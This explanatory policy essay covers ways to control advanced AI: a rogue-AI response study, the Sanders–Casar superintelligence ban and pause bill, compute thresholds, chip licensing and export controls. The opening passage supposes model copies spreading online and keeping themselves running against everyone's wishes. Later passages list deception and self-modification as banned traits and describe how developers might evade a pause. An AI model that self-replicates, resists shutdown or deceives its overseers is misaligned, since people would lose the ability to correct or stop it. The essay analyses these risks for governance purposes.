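In the most extreme case, copies of a model spread across the internet and keep themselves running against everyone's wishes. No one has seen this happen. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Vermeer of RAND, examines how governments could respond. They could detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics over a huge area. They could also try to shut down the global internet, or release specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computing power.

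None of these options looks like a usable kill switch. A nuclear pulse could cut off electricity and communications for millions of people, might start a war and would not necessarily destroy every machine running the model. The internet is made up of many thousands of separately run networks, designed to keep working when parts fail, so shutting it down would require many governments and companies to act together. A program sent to hunt the rogue AI would need to be capable enough to beat it, and might then be hard to control itself. Vermeer's assessment supports planning and cooperation before such an emergency, because the remedies afterwards are poor.

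Hardware currently limits where the largest models can run, which offers some protection. K3 needs at least eight of the most advanced chips, so it cannot run on ordinary home computers, and the owners of a suitable server would probably notice an unauthorized copy using all of its chips. This is one reason for the interest in chips with built-in off-switches. But the protection weakens as smaller models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models had a year or less before.

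## The Sanders–Casar pause bill and other controls on training and chips

Because nobody can recall weights that are on other people's machines, one way to control a model is to prevent it from being trained. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would act at that stage. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people at most mental work, and would pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written rules for them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

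### What the bill would ban and what it would pause

The bill's definition of superintelligence narrowed between its announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced version covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

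The change matters because some models may already match people at a broad range of tasks. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. Such a model is more likely to be legal under the narrower definition, but the definition leaves open whether models are compared with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

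The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for, which would mean a much milder rule. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a good objection, because any chatbot that can write a convincing lie can deceive humans, so a literal reading would outlaw nearly all chatbots. The sponsors could fix this by banning only systems that deceive their operators about something serious, or that pass a set threshold in tests.

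The pause is easier to apply because it has a numerical threshold, covering systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It has no end date, so Congress could prolong it without voting to extend it by underfunding the department. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before halting a training run.

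After the pause, a developer would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before deploying it publicly. The final approval is a deployment license. The charter and the plan resemble the development license that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023, and they would apply while a dangerous project could still be canceled cheaply.

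People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Dissolving a company does not destroy its model weights. Liquidators normally sell a failed company's assets to pay its creditors, and the weights might be its most valuable asset. The September summary would have the new department supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, which no deployment license or kill switch would do. But a company could be dissolved for training an advanced model during the pause even if the model was not superintelligent, so the law would need to cover that model's weights too.

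Existing models would probably stay in use unless they had one of the banned characteristics. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the pause applies to development. A company could therefore keep using its best finished model internally, and someone could still steal it.

The bill had no number when Roll Call reported on it. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, it was unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. In a September poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier, however, half of US adults said AI development should be paused. The bill's supporters included individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach". The bill will lapse if it has not passed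 when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### How a government could stop a training run

A rule on training needs some way to decide in advance which runs it covers. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so most proposals count the arithmetic operations needed to train it. For language models, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just below the bill's threshold. A developer knows the parameter and token counts before training starts, so it knows whether it needs permission.

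The count is only a rough guide to what a model can do. According to the law firm Cravath, regulators chose it to approximate a model's sophistication, but architecture and training methods can greatly change the total. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, and the company trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so an American company could have trained this large and capable model during the pause.

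Next, the government has to find out about large runs, including those that nobody declares. Training at this scale needs thousands of chips working together, which usually means a big data center. California's SB 1047 and a 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress both set the threshold for covered data centers at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. Real clusters are slower, but a run could still be over within a few days, so a quarterly report would arrive too late. The operator would have to notify the government before the run began.

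Smaller data centers could also train a covered model, given enough time. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision often used in training. A thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would pass 10²⁵ operations in about nine and a half months. That cluster has about 1% of the capacity of a covered data center in the 2024 bill. To enforce a limit of 10²⁵ operations, a government would therefore have to monitor much smaller facilities than the ones it would notice first.

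Inspectors would then have to check that the reports were true. An electricity bill can show that a building's chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. To tell which, inspectors would need logs of which programs ran on which chips, or devices that monitor traffic between the chips. A dishonest developer might also split a training run between several sites, or record part of it as research.

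In March 2026, Sanders had already introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the Department of Energy would also collect and publish data about AI data centers, which would give inspectors a list to start from. But halting construction would not stop anyone from training a model in existing data centers.

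### The threshold and the Claude models of 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. These figures pose a problem for most of the bills in Congress.

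Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill covers only systems above 10²⁶ operations, so it would have missed most of these models, as would SB 1047. The FRONTIER Act does better because it uses the same threshold to identify developers instead of models. If Anthropic has started one run above the threshold, it counts as a frontier developer, and its duties extend to its other frontier models as far as the bill's definitions allow. The Sanders–Casar threshold is ten times lower and would cover any model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan did not give a figure for each model, so it is unclear how many fall in that range.

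The overestimates are also a problem for enforcement. If outsiders who study these models closely can't work out how much computation went into them, a regulator can't either without the developer's records. The regulator could wrongly accuse a developer that complied, or miss one that went slightly over the limit and denied it.

Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. In its comments on a draft California report, the legal research group LawAI attributes this to better algorithms, distillation and the growing use of computation after training, and recommends making thresholds quick and easy to update. At the pre-2023 pace of improvement, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability fell tenfold in a little over two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated a faster pace, about sixfold a year, at which a tenfold reduction takes 15 months.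 If a pause lasted that long and its threshold stayed the same, a developer could train a model as good as today's 10²⁶-operation models without exceeding 10²⁵ operations.

That calculation assumes that researchers would keep finding better algorithms just as quickly during a pause. They might not, because finding them takes experiments, which need chips. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress but still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a pause limited only the size of each training run, a company could still do thousands of smaller ones. Limiting the company's total computing power would slow the search for better algorithms, but it would also restrict safety research and ordinary service to customers.

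Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with better algorithms, but it would also cover more and more people. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model halved every eight months, 10²⁵ operations would fall to about 3 × 10²⁰ after ten years. A single H100 could perform that many in less than two weeks at 40% of its full speed. At some point the government would have to stop lowering the threshold or start inspecting ordinary offices.

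### Licenses and off-switches inside chips

Some researchers would rather build the control into the chips, so that enforcement does not depend on finding every data center. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design called offline licensing, which works like a prepaid meter:

1. The chip stores an identity number and a key for checking digital signatures. When it starts up, it checks that its basic control software, the firmware, is genuine.
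2. The owner applies to a regulator, which signs a license for that particular chip. The license might allow a certain amount of computation or run until a certain date.
3. The owner loads the license onto the chip. The chip needs no internet connection for this, since a file on a memory stick would do.
4. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
5. When the license runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another one.

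The regulator can stop a chip by declining to issue its next license, so it never has to send a shutdown order. The kill switches in the AI Kill Switch Act work only if the company running the model obeys, but a licensed chip would stop once its license ran out, even if a smuggler or someone running stolen weights had it.

A license that meters a chip's arithmetic, however, cannot distinguish between models, so it would cover weather forecasts and bomb-making advice equally. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, examines the related idea of fixing the set of chips with which each chip can exchange data at high speed. A small group of chips could still run many models but would be poorly suited to training a very large one. This restriction would target training better than a meter would, although developers keep finding ways to train with slower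 connections between chips.

Parts of this technology are already on sale. Petrie found from public documents that the H100 seemed to have the security features that offline licensing needs, including firmware checks and protection against reinstalling older firmware. Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a license. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that estimates where a chip is from how quickly it answers messages. Signals can't travel faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Location checks could expose some smuggling, but they don't stop a chip from working. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, called for them on exported chips.

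Data-center chips that need a government license to run exist only as a design. Nvidia rejected off-switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), arguing that they would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. That objection is more serious for chips than it was for hosted services, because a flaw in one model of chip would affect every customer who bought it. With offline licensing, an attacker could not turn the chips off by sending a command, but could do so slowly by disabling the office that issues licenses. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could keep forbidden chips running indefinitely.

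Owners would also try to remove the lock. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast one of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Petrie concedes that people with physical access could attack a firmware lock, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips could be difficult and expensive. The millions of chips already sold are a bigger problem, because their owners would have to install the new firmware voluntarily, which a developer hoping to evade a pause would have little reason to do.

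### Export licenses for chips

The United States currently licenses AI hardware only for export. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, would make those licenses much harder to get. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on April 30 with five senators from both parties, including Cotton and Elizabeth Warren, and it went to the Banking Committee.

The bill would require a license to send an advanced data-center chip to any organization if it or its ultimate parent company is located or headquartered in a "country of concern", a list that includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A chip is covered if its total processing performance is at least 4,800. This measure multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number the chip works with, so an H100, at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores around 15,800. Slower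 chips are covered if they pack enough performance into a small area or if they move data quickly, which includes any data-center chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. Memory speed matters particularly for running finished models (inference), so the bill would restrict chips used for that as well as chips used for training.

The Commerce Department would have to send Congress each license application at least 30 days before approving it, with the number of chips and the name of the final user. It would have to certify that there were verifiable ways to ensure that the user would not support the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities. It would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the American lead in total installed computing power. General licenses, which cover a whole class of exports, would be forbidden.

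The bill would cancel all existing licenses for these sales on enactment. Officials would then have to reject every new application within one business day, until two weeks after the administration had given Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. This temporary ban would have a fairly clear end, unlike the Sanders–Casar pause.

A chip license can take effect years before a model exists, and it makes training and inference more expensive for a developer in China even if that developer doesn't accept American law. It doesn't affect chips already in China, smuggled chips or chips that China makes itself. A Chinese company could also rent chips in someone else's data center in a third country, a gap that the Remote Access Security Act is meant to close. The chip license bill places no limit on what American companies train at home. Its sponsors want the United States to win the AI race,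 whereas Sanders and Casar want to stop the race. Their bill would also use export controls, to keep superintelligence from being built abroad.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Some developers had already promised to pause voluntarily. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if those models outran its safeguards. It also quotes later promises by OpenAI and Meta to stop development in similar circumstances. The senator's office said none of the companies had done anything meaningful to keep these promises.

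On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could first improve its security and alignment. Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller research runs would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more powerful.

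The 14-day wait applies to internal use, so staff would have two weeks to study a model before it began helping to build its successor. The internal stage lasted six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview, and two weeks is a significant part of that. But it is a short time to find a well-hidden fault, and no outsider can order the company to wait longer.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the delay. Nobody can check their model of the future yet, but a small effect is plausible because other companies are not waiting and Anthropic's own researchers can keep improving algorithms in the meantime. The delay may be more useful for the security work done during it, because better-protected weights are harder to steal whenever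 dangerous capabilities arrive.

### Foreign developers, cheap training, surveillance and lost benefits

One company's delay has little effect, which is an argument for a rule that binds all companies. Opponents of the bill apply the same reasoning to countries, arguing that if only American developers stop, others will catch up. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins the race "wins". The critic Gary Marcus had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepted that a temporary pause might be needed, perhaps even for years, but opposed a permanent, unilateral ban.

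The objection grows stronger the longer the pause lasts. The best open models, most of them Chinese, have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, so American companies would still be ahead after a two-month pause but might not be after two years. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat without new American models to distill, and chip controls would slow them further, but there is little reason to expect either to stop them.

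Sanders and Casar want to negotiate international limits alongside the domestic pause. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits with Xi Jinping. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft treaty text that would postpone superintelligence until safeguards exist, potentially for decades. It concedes that no government is about to adopt it. A treaty would need the same inspections as a domestic pause, but between governments that trust each other much less. Passing the domestic pause first would show that such inspections can work, but it would also give up something American negotiators might have traded for China's agreement.

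Falling costs also weaken a domestic pause. SB 1047's two thresholds coincided at a price of $1 for every 10¹⁸ operations. At that price, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs $10 million, which many companies and some criminal groups could afford, and the same capability will keep getting cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor made much the same point against licensing, and the best reply is again that even a temporary delay has value. A pause that held only for the most expensive runs would still stop the models that go furthest beyond what people have tested.

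Enforcing even that much requires some surveillance. A government that keeps lists of who rents chips could learn about companies' secret projects, and a hostile official could use inspections to harass them. The intrusion is modest if data centers report only who their customers are and how many chips they use, as banks report large cash payments, but greater if inspectors read logs to distinguish training from inference. Licensed chips might reduce the need for these inspections by reporting a signed total of operations without revealing the data or the program, though owners would have to trust that the chips reported nothing else.

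A pause would also delay any benefits from the next models. Casar expressed excitement about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", and existing systems could continue to help with those. But any treatment that only a stronger model could find would come later, and some patients would die waiting for it. Supporters can answer that society can resume training after a mistaken pause but can't recall a dangerous model once copies are circulating. This answer is convincing for a short pause with a clear purpose, but less so for one that ends only when a new department is fully staffed, because a budget dispute in Congress would prolong the harm to patients.
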